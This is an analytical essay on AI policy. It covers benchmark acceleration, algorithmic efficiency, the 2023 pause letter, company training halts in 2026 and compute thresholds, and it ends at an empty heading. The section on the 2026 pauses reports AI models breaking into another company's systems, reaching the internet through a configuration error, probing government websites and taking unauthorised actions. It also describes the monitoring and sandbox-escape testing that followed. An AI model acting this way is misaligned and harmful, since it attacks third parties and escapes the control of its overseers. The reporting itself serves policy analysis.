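Anthropic made a bolder forecast in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected, by late 2026 or early 2027, systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quoted this advice in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* and was sceptical. As of December 2026, the forecast still has a few months to run, so it is too early to judge.

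### The pace quickened in 2024

A forecaster can be wrong about a single test by bad luck. A change in the overall pace matters more, because it throws off every forecast that assumed the old one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measures the pace by combining many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The underlying method appears in Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model m an ability C and each test b a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is then

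score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1.

With a slope of 1, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A model one unit stronger should score 73%, and a model two units stronger should score 88%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. The method can therefore compare a 2022 model with a 2025 model even if no single test suits both, provided enough other models were tested on overlapping sets of tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch chose a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

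In data running to the end of 2025, Epoch found that the best score on this index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. A line fitted with one bend is 90% steeper after the bend, which falls in April 2024. As a rough check, the best model's published score rose 17 points between the end of 2021 and the end of 2023, from 109 to 126, and then 28 points to 154 by the end of 2025. The 2021 score is uncertain, because Epoch's interval for that model, Google's GLaM, runs from 89 to 116.

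Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding more thoroughly. For each of four measures of ability, the researchers tried eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data only, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines described those three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

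One of the three was the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Its acceleration came in October 2024 and was smaller, at 40%. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems for which a model gets five attempts to write working code, showed no acceleration.

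The rise of reasoning models is the most likely cause, but the dates don't match exactly. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model in Epoch's data, in September 2024, five months after the index began rising faster. Developers also increased reinforcement learning and inference compute at about the same time, and Epoch can't separate the effects of these changes. The three measures that accelerated draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can mark the answers and reinforcement learning works best. A legislator worried about persuasion or military planning can't assume the same acceleration in those areas.

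### Can any scale show an acceleration?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, rejects this kind of measurement altogether. Saying that progress doubled requires a scale on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature, and Lewis argues that AI has no such scale. Epoch's formula uses an S-shaped curve that treats going from 27% to 50% on a test as equal to going from 50% to 73%. Other curves fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently.

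Lewis concedes that changing the curve would mostly alter details. The more serious problem is that people design tests to separate the models available at the time. If they start writing tests that cover a narrower range of ability, the index can rise faster without any change in the models. The formula can distinguish this effect from real improvement only by assuming that every test follows a curve of the same basic shape. The index and the time horizon both depend on such tests, so their agreement about 2024 could come from a shared flaw. Epoch's trials on later data don't rule out this problem, because a curve can predict future scores well even on a scale with unequal units.

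Lewis is right about the size of the acceleration, and "almost twice as fast" is best read as describing the index. But he accepts that tests can usually show which of two models is better, and most judgments about old proposals need little more than that. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether a model could win Olympiad gold by July 2025, or when a cheap model first overtook an expensive one.

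### How much cheaper does an ability become each year?

An efficiency estimate compares the training compute developers need to reach a given level of ability at two dates. If reaching a certain score took 6 × 10^25 FLOP last year and takes 10^25 this year, efficiency has risen sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the same improvement also lets a developer get a higher score from the old amount of compute.

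Many published estimates of algorithmic progress are close to threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three: an Epoch estimate that the compute required halves every eight months (about 2.8-fold a year), a guess of fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of threefold based on the prices of open models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates about sixfold, using the ability scores from its index. The highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

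These estimates partly measure different things. The classic threefold estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training. MIRI's covers 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages. It also measures catch-up gains, by fitting a line through the models that reached each ability level with less compute than any earlier model. This can overstate progress in the best methods when the first model to reach a level used more compute than necessary. Suppose one company reaches a certain score with 5 × 10^26 FLOP when a rival could have done it with 6 × 10^25. A year later someone does it with 10^25. The catch-up gain is fiftyfold, but the best methods have improved only sixfold. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of the essay objected on these grounds that a few compute-heavy models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, account for most of the result.

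The compute saved by a better algorithm also depends on the size of the experiment. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses the change from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, on which modern language models are based. The transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 6 at 10^15 FLOP and 28 at 10^17. At the scale its inventors used in 2017, the projected factor was about 91. If this pattern is typical, no single yearly figure for such savings is right for both a university laboratory and a leading company.

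A law's effect depends heavily on which figure is used. This table shows how long it would take, at a constant rate, for the compute needed for an ability to fall from 10^26 FLOP today to 10^25 or 10^23 FLOP.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time until it takes 10^25 FLOP | Time until it takes 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 3.9 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 2.5 years |
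| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.7 years |

Sixfold a year seems the best general estimate for recent years. The older rate, a doubling every nine months, implied that a tenfold saving would take 30 months, about twice as long. Despite the objection, the catch-up figure may be more relevant to a fixed compute threshold, because a regulator who bases the threshold on the first dangerous model will misjudge it just as badly if that model was wasteful.

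Restricting compute would not necessarily have stopped algorithmic gains. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind each original paper. A cap at the training compute of GPT-2, or at eight modern chips, would still have allowed about half of them. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. These estimates leave out failed experiments and later trials at full scale, so they understate the compute the research used. The list also omits the secret improvements of companies such as OpenAI. Among improvements that took significant compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap might be more restrictive in future.

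### More builders, and stronger leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown showed in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that efficiency gains have two effects. Under the access effect, more developers can attain a given ability as the compute needed for it falls. Under the performance effect, every developer, including the richest, gets more ability from the same compute. The common claim that efficiency gains make powerful AI available to everyone accounts for only the access effect.

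Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and efficiency improves sixfold a year. A company that can afford 10^26 FLOP reaches that ability after one year. A company with a tenth of the budget reaches it about fifteen months later, but by then the richer company can train a model that would have taken 6 × 10^27 FLOP at the start. The richer company reaches each dangerous ability first, which gives a government some warning, and it may have the best defensive tools when others reach the same ability.

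Both effects show up in Epoch's scores. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on its release in March 2023. Two years later Google released Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, and it scored 130.7. The two scores' intervals overlap, so the models are best treated as roughly level. By then OpenAI's o1 had reached 142.3. The gap can also be shorter than two years. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model with freely available weights, passed o1-preview's score after four months, and distillation can shorten the gap further.

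Pilz and colleagues assume in their model that everyone gains equally from improved efficiency. Leaders gain more than followers if the largest savings appear only at large scale, as with the transformer, but followers gain more if they can learn from the leaders' published methods or model outputs.

### Compute still matters, and AI now does some of the research

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan has seen figures that outsiders can only estimate. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* had earlier described the same change across the industry, as companies found that extra reasoning training gave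 gains comparable to those from a larger pretraining run, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible. Researchers often multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. If efficiency grows sixfold a year and a company's training runs grow threefold, effective compute grows eighteenfold, and efficiency supplies about 62% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share at perhaps 60% or 80%. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take a great deal of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this link. In the model, slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress, and so slows the growth of the time horizon. The model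 assumes that software will not improve itself without more hardware.

AI's own contribution to research now gives reason to doubt that assumption. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outsiders have come to measuring that contribution. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate, from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

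METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck ahead.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates what it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If algorithms normally supply two thirds of progress and training compute the other third, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must run 2.5 times as fast to double the total, because 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. If research speed depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, rising with the square root of each, labour must be about six times as productive. Cotra allows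 a range of four to nine, then raises the figure to perhaps ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve, which is strikingly close to Cotra's figure, though both are uncertain.

There are good reasons for caution about the doubling itself. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave accelerations of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Such estimates can also change a lot with the chosen start date. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which used Anthropic's earlier data, starting the fast period at the release of Claude Opus 4.5 gave an acceleration of 1.86 times, while starting it one model later gave 4.28. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up, or have made a one-off jump in training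 compute. METR had access to evidence that bears on these explanations, but Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

Even so, a real acceleration is more likely than not, and few people predicted its size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. *METR Time Horizons* had forecast that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but progress has not slowed so far, at least at Anthropic. If AI keeps speeding up the search for better algorithms, even the sixfold figure for yearly efficiency gains will be too low.

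### Four errors that matter for policy

- **Timing.** Abilities in mathematics and programming came years earlier than most forecasters expected, so rules that depended on slow drafting or rare reviews had less time than their authors thought. Where an ability depended on robots or on institutions changing, they sometimes had more.
- **The source of progress.** Better algorithms and later training stages turned out to supply much of the progress, which weakens every proposal that relied on the size of a training run.
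- **Who can build.** Few organisations could build the very best models for a time after each advance, as licensing requires, but followers sometimes needed only months.
- **Which harms come first.** Fake news from language models was slower to appear than OpenAI had feared in 2019. By contrast, Forecasting Research Institute (2025) found that AI had matched a team of expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems by early 2025, when most of the experts it surveyed had expected this in 2030 or later. Passing such a test is not the same as causing an epidemic, but a policy that waited for the expected date would have had no safeguards in place when the ability arrived.

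## Would a pause in 2023 have helped?

A pause in 2023 probably would not have helped much. The halt proposed in the Future of Life Institute's open letter in March 2023 would have affected one publicly known very large training run, Google's Gemini, and delayed the most advanced AI by zero to about three months. OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their own training in 2026, which shows that a company can stop and restart but is little evidence of whether companies would have kept to an industry-wide halt.

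In its open letter of 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". Other work could continue, and the Institute wanted researchers to use the time to make existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to understand. If the pause had begun that day, the minimum period would have ended in late September.

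### Which runs would have stopped?

OpenAI had the most powerful model and, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, was not training a bigger one. Asked about the letter at an MIT event in April, Altman said the company was not training GPT-5 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model*, 2023). In May he repeated this under oath to a Senate subcommittee and added that OpenAI had no plans to start in the next six months (*Some quotes from Tuesday’s Senate hearing on AI*). In June he said the company was "nowhere close" to GPT-5 (The Decoder, *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, 2023).

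Six months from the hearing was mid-November, well after the proposed pause would have ended. Altman had an interest in sounding restrained, and OpenAI could have trained a large model under another name without contradicting him. But OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, which fits what he said.

Google did have a training run under way. At its developer conference in May, Google (2023) described Gemini, its next model, as "still in training". The dataset *Compute-intensive models* dates the largest version, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, to 6 December 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about 2.4 times its estimate for GPT-4.

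Anthropic was still pitching investors on a "Claude-next" ten times more powerful than existing models, according to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023). It planned to build the model over 18 months for a billion dollars, and estimated that the training run would take around 10^25 FLOP, less than half of Epoch's figure for GPT-4. The organisers had explained their request as a pause on models larger than GPT-4. On that reading, Anthropic could have gone ahead with a model it expected to be far more powerful.

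| Developer | Position during the proposed pause | Next large model, with Epoch's estimate of its compute | Compared with GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) | Would a limit at GPT-4's size have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Training Gemini | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.4 times | Probably |
| OpenAI | Not training GPT-5 | GPT-4 Turbo, 2.2 × 10^25 | About equal | Too close to tell |
| Anthropic | Raising money for a larger model | Claude 3 Opus, 1.6 × 10^25 | 0.8 times | Probably not |
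| Inflection AI | Not known | Inflection-2, 1.0 × 10^25 | 0.5 times | No |

Most of these figures are rough. Epoch inferred several of them from test scores, and when it tried that method on models of known size, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its list also covers only models that developers made public, so it would miss a large training run that failed. OpenAI kept GPT-4's training compute secret, so Google could not have known exactly where the pause's limit lay unless OpenAI told it.

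The signatories' fallback was a government moratorium, which would probably have come too late. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 came quickly for an AI rule, and it only required companies to file reports. A moratorium that took as long would have begun five weeks before Google announced Gemini Ultra, when its training was presumably over.

### How much delay would six months have bought?

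A pause on large training runs would stop the growth in their compute but not improvements in algorithms. Suppose the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows twelvefold. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounts for 44% of that growth (log 3 / log 12) and compute for 56%. If large runs stopped for six months while researchers kept finding better methods, the industry would lose 56% of six months' progress, or about 3.3 months.

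Developers would make up part of that delay. If a company about to start a six-month run on its existing chips received enough new ones during the pause to double its cluster, the run would take three months afterwards and finish three months late instead of six. The company's next run might not be late at all, because the pause would not slow chip deliveries.

A pause could also slow research itself, for example by frightening investors or by stopping the large trials that show whether a new method works at full scale. All of this fits into one formula:

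delay = T × [(1 − e)(1 − c) + e × s]

T is the length of the pause, e is the share of progress that comes from efficiency, c is the share of the missed compute growth that developers later regain, and s is the fraction by which the pause slows efficiency research. The table gives the delay from a six-month pause.

| Growth per year | Share from efficiency | Only large runs stop | Developers later regain half the lost compute growth | Research also runs at half speed, and nobody catches up |
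|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 4-fold, efficiency 3-fold | 44% | 3.3 months | 1.7 months | 4.7 months |
| Compute 3-fold, efficiency 6-fold | 62% | 2.3 months | 1.1 months | 4.1 months |
| Efficiency supplies most progress | 80% | 1.2 months | 0.6 months | 3.6 months |

The top row suits 2023 best, since the estimate of threefold efficiency gains rests on data up to that year. The lower rows are closer to conditions in 2026. A halt to only giant training runs would therefore have delayed progress more in 2023 than it would now. As efficiency gains account for more of AI progress, the effect of a pause depends increasingly on whether it slows research, which the letter did not ask for.

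A pause might even have sped up progress. A ban on large runs would have freed thousands of chips for experiments, and the letter encouraged work on making existing models more accurate. If efficiency gains account for 80% of progress, research would have had to run only a quarter faster during the pause to cancel the whole delay. Under the assumptions in the top row, it would have had to run at more than twice its normal speed, which is hard to believe.

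These calculations assume that progress was smooth and spread across the industry, but in 2023 it came in a few large steps. OpenAI, the leader, had no successor to GPT-4 in training and would have lost little. Google would have lost up to six months on Gemini Ultra, which might then have appeared in the middle of 2024. The pause would therefore mainly have slowed Google, which was trying to catch up, and prolonged OpenAI's lead. The lower half of the range, from nothing to about a month and a half, is therefore more likely.

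### The case for the letter and the case against it

Supporters of a pause pointed out that scientists had halted research before. The Future of Life Institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where researchers who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) agreed on rules for resuming them. Biotechnology then flourished. The letter's footnotes also list human cloning and the editing of inheritable genes as technologies that societies have held back.

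Asilomar is a precedent for scientists agreeing to wait, but it is also evidence against a six-month timetable. Biologists called for the halt in July 1974 and met the following February, and the US issued official guidelines in June 1976, almost two years after the call. The biologists also worked mostly in universities on public grants, so a government could enforce the rules by withholding money, whereas Google and OpenAI were companies competing for customers.

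The organisers believed that the companies would privately like a pause but felt unable to stop alone because of competition, and that a joint commitment would relieve the pressure. This view gained some support in 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government to help build a way of slowing development if needed. But wanting a joint pause doesn't mean the companies could check that the others had stopped, and in 2023 no law even required a company to report a large training run.

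Supporters also credited the letter with drawing public attention. By the institute's count, more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed within days, though pranksters had added some false names. UNESCO used the letter to press its member states to act on its AI ethics principles. That evidence comes from the organisers, and GPT-4 was attracting much attention without their help. The letter's publicity may still have done more good than the pause would have, since publicity didn't depend on any laboratory agreeing to stop.

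Critics worried most about rivals abroad. The institute replied that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'", and it was probably right about 2023. The earliest Chinese model on Epoch's list of training runs above 10^25 FLOP appears to be GLM-4, from January 2024, and Epoch estimates it used little more than half of GPT-4's compute. The objection is stronger for longer pauses. DeepSeek was only four months behind OpenAI's first reasoning model, so a foreign rival that ignored a year-long pause today could well take the lead.

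The weakest part of the letter was its plan for the pause. It called for new protocols to ensure that systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", but nobody had a test that could show this, so nobody could have said when the work was finished. The organisers also wanted new regulators, auditing and liability rules, and conceded that these would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Anthropic's scaling policy and the executive order set some rules that autumn anyway, while training continued.

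A pause would still have done little harm. It would have expired by itself, and the public would have waited a few months longer for somewhat better products. If a dangerous ability had appeared in early 2024, even a short delay could have been very valuable. None did, so there would have been little to use the extra months on. The main way a 2023 pause could have been valuable is by leaving behind a working system for checking who was training which models, which the companies' employees were still asking for three years later.

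### Longer halts, and a ceiling that falls

Two other proposals had no fixed end. One, OpenAI's 2018 Charter, promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to AGI first, which is in effect a pause by one company for the benefit of another. With one fewer rival, the leading project would have been under less pressure to skip precautions. The promise was never meant to slow AI down, and if OpenAI had handed its staff and chips to the leading project, that project would probably have gone faster.

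OpenAI's Charter promised that the company would stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building AGI, and would help it instead. That works if two companies are racing, but if there are five, the leader still has three competitors after OpenAI steps aside. The clause didn't apply in March 2023 because OpenAI was itself in front. By 2025 the case for using it was stronger. Anyone who believed Anthropic's forecast of Nobel-level systems by early 2027, and accepted such systems as AGI, could have argued that a rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, the Charter's typical trigger. OpenAI kept competing. No outsider could hold it to the promise, because it had reserved the right to judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough.

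Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, declined to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. In a TIME essay published a week after the letter's date, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. Under his proposal, governments would cap the compute anyone, including militaries, could use to train a model, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. They would also track every advanced chip sold and be willing to use air strikes to destroy data centres that broke the rules. He expected superhuman AI built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, and he was prepared to accept a serious risk of war to prevent it.

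Whatever one makes of the air strikes, Yudkowsky saw the efficiency problem in March 2023, before any government had adopted a compute threshold. The arithmetic behind a falling ceiling is simple. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the ceiling has to fall by the same factor for the most capable legal model to stay the same:

ceiling after t years = starting ceiling / g^t

A compute ceiling set in March 2023 at Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would have to fall to about 8 × 10^23 FLOP after three years to offset threefold annual efficiency gains, or to about 10^23 FLOP to offset sixfold gains. An official who assumed threefold gains when the true rate was sixfold would therefore have left the ceiling eight times too high by March 2026, and the error would keep growing.

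Enforcement gets harder at the same rate. With chips that perform 10^15 operations a second at full speed, the starting ceiling corresponds to 10,000 chips running for 24 days. Few organisations could do that in 2023, and it would be difficult to hide. After three years of sixfold gains each year, the ceiling would correspond to 46 chips running for the same 24 days, and a university department can own that many. Inspectors who began by monitoring a handful of companies would then have to monitor thousands of laboratories and small firms.

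The ceiling would not stop efficiency from improving, either. About half of the improvements on Barnett's list would have been possible even under a cap at GPT-2's compute. Lowering the ceiling can slow progress for years, but regulators have to keep lowering it, and each reduction makes ordinary research illegal for more people.

Whether the proposal was a good one depends almost entirely on the chance of catastrophe. The ceiling would have ruled out, by design, every later model that clearly surpassed GPT-4, along with whatever those models have contributed to medicine and science. That loss is small to someone who thinks AI is very likely to cause human extinction, but someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand would consider a ceiling backed by threats of war much more dangerous than the problem it addresses. Nothing that happened between 2023 and 2026 settles this, because Yudkowsky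 did not expect the kind of models available so far to cause extinction.

### The pauses that did happen

In 2026 two of the leading AI companies stopped some training, although no law or treaty required it. OpenAI described the first halt in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. In July its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out advanced cyberattacks without human help. Anthropic disclosed its own halt two weeks later, and OpenAI announced another in September.

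| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reported in August | The Hugging Face incident and early test results for Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Isolating research systems from the internet; wider monitoring |
| Anthropic, reported on 1 September | Unauthorised actions by its models, disclosed in July | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models; some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks, with some of the work still on hold | Real-time monitoring; stronger test environments |
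| OpenAI, announced on 25 September | A research model's use of a configuration error to reach the internet | Training of its most capable models | Until 1 October | Blocking internet access; using AI agents to look for ways out |

All three were narrower than the headlines suggested. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) refers to a pause in "certain frontier training". Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says of the two companies that "neither is stopping".

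The reports also differ about the September halt. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) says that OpenAI announced it hours after admitting that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) gives the company's later explanation, the configuration error. Both could be true, since Condon reports the timing and not a cause. *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) puts the length of the halt at 11 days, which would mean that training stopped around 20 September, several days before the public heard about it.

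The companies appear to have used the time well. OpenAI built a monitoring system meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't tell within another 30 minutes whether the alarm is false, they are expected to stop the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. During the September halt, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning.

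It is harder to say how much safer the models became. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did, though models may behave differently outside a test. OpenAI credits several long-running lines of research for Astra's behaviour, so the pause can't explain all of the improvement.

These halts answer one objection to the 2023 letter, that no company would ever stop while its competitors carried on. Two companies did, while both were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI wrote that the security work brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The halts also suggest why a pause might succeed. The staff had a known fault to fix and could tell when they had fixed it, neither of which was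 true of the 2023 signatories.

They are much weaker evidence about a pause across all companies. A company can stop for two weeks and keep its customers and competitive position, but it may not be able to do so for six months. Both companies acted after an embarrassing incident, whereas the letter asked them to act before anything had gone wrong. Each also chose for itself what to stop and when to start again. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause if its models outgrew its ability to control them. Part of Anthropic's reasoning was about what happens when one developer stops alone.

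The halts also do not show that a government would enforce a longer one. In the week of OpenAI's September announcement, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about the dangers of AI. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. Critics made the same argument in 2023, and a binding pause would need Trump's cooperation more than any other official's.

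The other gap is verification. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions, and the events of that autumn support his view. In August, Anthropic was still arguing that its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its own partial halt on 1 September. OpenAI restarted its most advanced training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October. A competitor that had paused in return could have gone three weeks without knowing that OpenAI had restarted.

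## Would training-compute thresholds have caught the models that mattered?

A compute threshold attaches legal duties to the largest models but, unlike a pause, lets developers keep training. The usual American threshold, 10^26 FLOP, would have missed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. The EU's threshold, 10^25, has probably done better. Both numbers date from late 2023, when most forecasters expected the largest training runs to keep growing quickly.

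### What each threshold triggers

Crossing a threshold can mean anything from filing a report to breaking an international ban.

| Rule | Models above the line | Status | What crossing the line triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | In force October 2023 to January 2025 | Reports to the government on current and planned training, security and safety tests |
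| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, counting all work to improve the model before release | In force | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
| California's SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 | Safety duties before training and before release |
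| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, counting later training stages | In force since January 2026 | A public report on each such model; a published safety framework as well if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Miotti and Wasil's global cap | More than 10^21 FLOP | Never adopted | A ban |

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the duties under the executive order and the AI Act. The exact definitions in SB 53 come from the California Department of Technology, which must review them every year. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets no standard for what a company's safety framework must contain and only requires the company to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most powerful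 models too.

A threshold's errors matter more when it triggers a ban than when it triggers a report. Officials lose some information when a model falls below a reporting threshold, but the developer may still test it carefully, whereas a dangerous model that falls below a ban's threshold is exactly what the ban was meant to prevent. A ban also stops harmless work that a reporting rule would only require developers to disclose. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would reach Miotti and Wasil's cap in under twelve days, so their treaty would have outlawed a great deal of harmless university research.

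The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have covered a model only if its training met both a compute threshold and a $100 million cost threshold, so falling computing prices could have exempted models that met the compute threshold. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, so the bill applies. If the price of computing halves, the same run costs about $69 million and the bill no longer applies, although the model is just as capable. A state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year from 2027, but it could have changed only the compute threshold, while the cost threshold rose with inflation.

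### How fast a fixed number goes out of date

The arithmetic is the same as for Yudkowsky's falling ceiling. If an ability takes C FLOP today and efficiency improves g-fold a year, then after t years it takes

C / g^t.

President Biden signed the executive order about 3.1 years before December 2026. If efficiency has improved threefold a year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP to train then would take 10^26 / 3^3.1 now, or about 3 × 10^24. If efficiency has improved sixfold a year, it would take about 4 × 10^23.

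| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed in December 2026 | When it drops below the EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (doubling every 16 months) | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Spring 2028 |
| 3-fold | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Late 2025 |
| 6-fold | 4 × 10^23 FLOP | Early 2025 |
| 16-fold | 2 × 10^22 FLOP | August 2024 |

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* gives the slowest rate and concludes that even at that rate, California would have to update SB 53 repeatedly.

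Comparing GPT-4 with Gemma 3 27B, which was released two years later and scores about the same on Epoch's index, gives a rough check. Google trained Gemma's 27 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. The compute needed to reach GPT-4's level of ability therefore fell ninefold in two years, or threefold a year, from above the EU's threshold to well below it. This somewhat overstates the reduction, because Gemma learned partly from the outputs of a larger model whose training compute isn't in the total.

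The formula also does not account for the fact that some improvements, like the transformer, save more compute in large runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some even make small runs less efficient. A small laboratory far below the threshold may therefore gain less than the formula suggests, so old abilities would spread to small developers more slowly.

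For the leading companies, running the formula backwards is more useful. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 is about as capable as one that would have taken 3 × 10^27 FLOP with the methods of October 2023. If they become six times as efficient each year, the figure is about 2.6 × 10^28. The American threshold therefore now allows 30 to 260 times as much effective compute as it did when the order came out.

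### Following the leaders or marking a danger

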